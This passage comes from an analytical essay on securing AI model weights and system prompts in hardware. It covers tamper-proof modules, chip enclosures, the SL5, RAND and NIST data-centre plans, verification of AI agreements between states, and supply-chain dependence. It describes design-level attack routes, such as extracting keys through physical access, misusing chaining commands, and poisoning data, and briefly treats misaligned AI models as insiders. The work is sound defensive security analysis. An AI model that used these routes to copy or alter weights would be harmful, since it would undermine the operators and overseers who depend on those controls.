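The write-once memory is the most useful part for integrity because software could not edit the weights after loading. The module would still have to check the weights' signature during loading, or somebody could load the wrong model. It would also need to protect the system prompt, which normally reaches a model as part of its input. In the dosing example, an administrator could delete "Never" from the prompt before it entered the module, even if the module were perfectly sealed.

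Several practical problems stand in the way:

- **Heat.** An H100 can use about 700 watts, so a module with eight of them would have to shed 5.6 kilowatts through a casing that leaves no gap for a probe.
- **Links between chips.** At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s. The designers must either seal all the chips in one large enclosure or encrypt the links between smaller ones. Gekker and colleagues suggest a total performance loss of less than 10%, and encryption already slows direct transfers between Blackwell GPUs by 11–18%.
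- **Updates.** Developers replace their models often, and a memory that can be written only once would need new hardware, or a safe way to erase it, for each version. Firmware repairs also change the module's measurements, so each one could lock out genuine modules or give an attacker an opening.
- **Answers.** Someone can collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them, a method called *distillation*. The module could return less detail or add noise, but Gekker and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

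Security planners cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to take several years.

### Seals and enclosures

As with HSMs, an enclosure for an AI chip can be *tamper-evident*, so that opening it leaves visible damage, or *tamper-responding*, so that opening it erases the keys. A typical tamper-responding design wraps the device in a mesh of fine wires. If a drill cuts a wire or connects two, a battery-powered circuit detects the change and erases the keys.

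A broken seal is more useful against modification than against theft, because the operator can undo a modification by reloading the signed files. This works only if somebody inspects the seal and the intruder did not also take a signing key.

Erasing a 32-byte key takes almost no time and makes an encrypted copy of the weights useless. But an AI chip holds the weights unencrypted while it computes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires tamper protection wherever confidential data are unencrypted, including in the computing cores.

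Enclosures also make repairs harder. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. A technician cannot simply open an enclosure to replace a part if opening it erases its keys, and a false alarm would take working chips out of service.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists heat, power supply and packaging among the difficulties of tamper-proofing AI chips. The paper, which grew out of a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, reports little earlier work on the subject. Laboratories have tested HSM enclosures for years, but the claim that a sealed GPU would resist a state attacker is still a prediction.

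### Three plans for the whole data centre

Three documents from 2026 cover security beyond the chip. Thiergart and colleagues wrote a draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, an industry group. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a special building for running trained models. Guo and Tomlinson wrote NIST SP 800-239, a draft analysis from the US standards agency.

| Document | How it was made | Who paid | Status | Role for TEEs |
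|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Nine months of workshops and research, with a technical group of about 100 people | A non-profit group, whose description of itself names no funder | Version 0.1 | Required inside the AI chip, in a stronger form than today's |
| RAND | Research started by RAND itself, with peer review | RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts | A design, with prototypes recommended | None mentioned in the summary |
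| Guo and Tomlinson | Comparison of AI data centres with scientific supercomputers | US government | First public draft; comments closed in September 2026 | Recommended as one measure among several |

#### The SL5 Standard

The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is planning for attacks by the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

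The standard puts everything on a network with no outside connection. Inside this network, *weight enclaves* (guarded parts of a building, not SGX enclaves) hold the most sensitive models and may run only tested and signed code. Two authorised people must approve critical operations on the weights, and nobody may be alone in the protected areas.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second would allow about 25,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each, but copying a 140 GB model would take 16 days and a 2 TB model about 230. The standard does not specify the actual limit.

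This is a clever defence against theft, but it is almost useless against modification, because deleting one word from a system prompt takes only a few bytes, and those bytes travel into the system rather than out of it. Signed code, the closed network and the two-person rules do more to protect integrity.

Thiergart and colleagues do not consider current GPUs good enough. NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on a TEE in the CPU to protect GPU memory and check code, and NVIDIA does not claim that it resists physical attacks. The standard instead requires the AI chip itself to block access by the host, verify every program it runs and encrypt its links to other chips.

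Even if a chip runs only signed programs, a hostile host could run them in an order that copies the weights out, much as early attacks on HSMs combined permitted commands. The chip's firmware could enforce an approved order, as it does in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Developers could also merge many small operations into a few larger ones and check those thoroughly.

Attackers can also get in through new data, so the standard keeps all outside data in a separate area until automated tools, and in some cases people, have checked them. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known method reliably detects poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker. Their first version contains no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI models, although they treat such models as a kind of insider and expect many of the same defences to work.

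Chip providers, data-centre operators and security staff from AI developers took part. They know the practical limits, but some could sell what the standard requires.

#### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's design covers only *inference*, the running of a finished model, which makes the problem smaller. It divides the building into strictly separate parts connected by *data diodes*, devices that physically let data through in only one direction. One simple kind has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a sensor at the other.

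A data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, prevents the back-and-forth exchange that many network attacks need. But a service that answers questions needs one path in and another out, so diodes cannot block a malicious question or a leak hidden in an answer. RAND also recommends using communication protocols with mathematical proofs and keeping each component's features to a minimum.

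Because the software is fixed, administrators have no routine way to alter the model or its filters. This helps protect integrity but also slows the repair of flaws. RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most services, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Separation and one-way links would remain useful if a TEE failed, and the summary does not rule out using TEEs inside each part. RAND says that operators could build such a centre today with proven technologies. The technologies may well be proven individually, but the recommendation to begin with detailed design and prototypes suggests that they have not been proven together.

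In their slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) applied a method from safety engineering to the same kind of attacker. They concluded that accurate detail requires specialists in each subject.

#### NIST's draft

Guo and Tomlinson recommend hardware roots of trust and confidential computing alongside *zero trust*, which means checking every request, even those from inside the network. They also want a person to approve each model before it goes into service.

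The draft's claim that confidential computing "ensures" that data stay isolated from the data centre's operators is too strong, because the experiments with memory interposers showed that an operator with physical access can get around the isolation. The draft also leaves the security of buildings, staff and supply chains to other work.

The draft is more useful on *silent data corruption*, in which a defective chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. Software checks and repeated calculations can catch such errors, but attestation cannot, because a genuine chip with a valid attestation report can still make them.

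Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data centres still lack established security standards of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also treats these centres as a distinct class of infrastructure, with hostile states and skilled insiders among the likely attackers. NIST's draft is meant to lay the groundwork for later guidelines, so it is not binding.

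### When rival states do not trust the same chips

The same hardware could help states verify an agreement about AI. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would report how much computing a training run used, which other chips they were connected to, or where they were located. Gekker and colleagues suggest that weight modules could support agreements on who may use a model.

Rival states may have no chip that they both trust. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips. China would have to trust reports signed with an American company's keys, and the United States would have to trust reports from chips in Chinese buildings, where the owner has unlimited time and physical access. TEE.fail showed that an owner with such access can extract a signing key, which a state could use to forge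 reports of any workload.

A verification scheme can avoid this by not trusting the AI chips. The inspected state records digests of its models, inputs and results. Inspectors then choose some jobs at random and repeat them on a simple machine that both sides have examined. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 500 has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If only one record in 100,000 is false, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

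Two governments can examine and guard one small machine for repeating declared jobs much more easily than they can trust 100,000 GPUs in another country. Supporters of secure hardware could rightly reply that this machine must itself be tamper-proof, because the repeated jobs need the real weights, and that repeating declared jobs doesn't reveal undeclared chips, which inspectors would have to find in other ways. But O'Gara and colleagues themselves say that tamper protection may have to withstand attacks by states and needs more research. Until it can withstand such attacks, chip reports can support an agreement between rivals, but the agreement should not depend mainly on them.

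### Hardware secured against its owner

The free software campaigner Richard Stallman has called trusted computing "treacherous computing", because when a computer protects secrets from its owner, somebody else controls it. The manufacturer, or a government that can give the manufacturer orders, decides which software the computer will accept.

Proposals for AI chips give grounds for this worry. O'Gara and colleagues describe *offline licensing*, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. They suggest that chip companies could use such controls to enforce their terms of service, for instance to stop customers from training AI on cheaper gaming cards. They also warn that careless designs could aid government surveillance.

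Owners also lose the ability to fix their own firmware. The SL5 Standard requires AI chips to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. This blocks an intruder's firmware, but it also means that owners cannot install their own fix if the manufacturer decides that a flaw needs no action, as AMD did with BadFuse.

In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed an "owner override" that would let owners make their computers send any attestation report they chose. The override would restore owners' control, but remote users could no longer learn anything from a report.

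The usual reply is that most people who use a large AI model do not own the server, so hardware that resists tampering by its owner protects them against a powerful company. A hospital that rents a server can check that the cloud company has not altered its model, without giving up control of any machine it owns.

This is convincing for attestation that customers choose and whose reference values they control, but much less so for a licence that a manufacturer or government imposes. The two can use almost identical circuits, so the important decisions are who holds the keys and who can change the rules. Gekker and colleagues note that the chip vendor manages the keys in TEE systems by default, and that weight modules may need a different arrangement.

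### Dependence on foreign manufacturers

A European or Asian government that protects its models with NVIDIA, AMD or Intel chips relies on American companies for the root of trust. Even if those companies are honest, they may have to obey a US government order. O'Gara and colleagues mention location checks that could lead to chips being deactivated in countries under export controls, so this dependence could threaten availability as well as integrity.

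American planners similarly worry about foreign parts. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states may install backdoors in servers, AI chips and network equipment, which come from all over the world. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US government map these supply chains and discourage purchases from China. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that someone who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection.

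Security planners recommend testing a sample of AI chips before use and inspecting critical parts with methods such as X-rays. These checks should catch counterfeits and crude changes. A small change to a chip with billions of transistors would be much harder to find, and a sample may not include the altered chip.

A country could build its own processors, as China does with Hygon, or use open designs such as Caliptra, although users must still trust the factory that makes the chips. A domestic chip moves the trust to a company under the country's own laws, which may satisfy the government but not foreign customers.

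The SL5 Standard requires network traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so the data stay secret if either device works properly. It doesn't require two suppliers for AI chips, because a chip that computes on unencrypted weights can leak them even if the other chips are secure.

Buying chips from two manufacturers could help more with integrity, because the operator could compare the chips' answers, just as a developer can compare answers from two companies' data centres. An attacker would have to compromise both chips in the same way to change the sampled answers unnoticed. However, the operator would have to pay for a second set of hardware.
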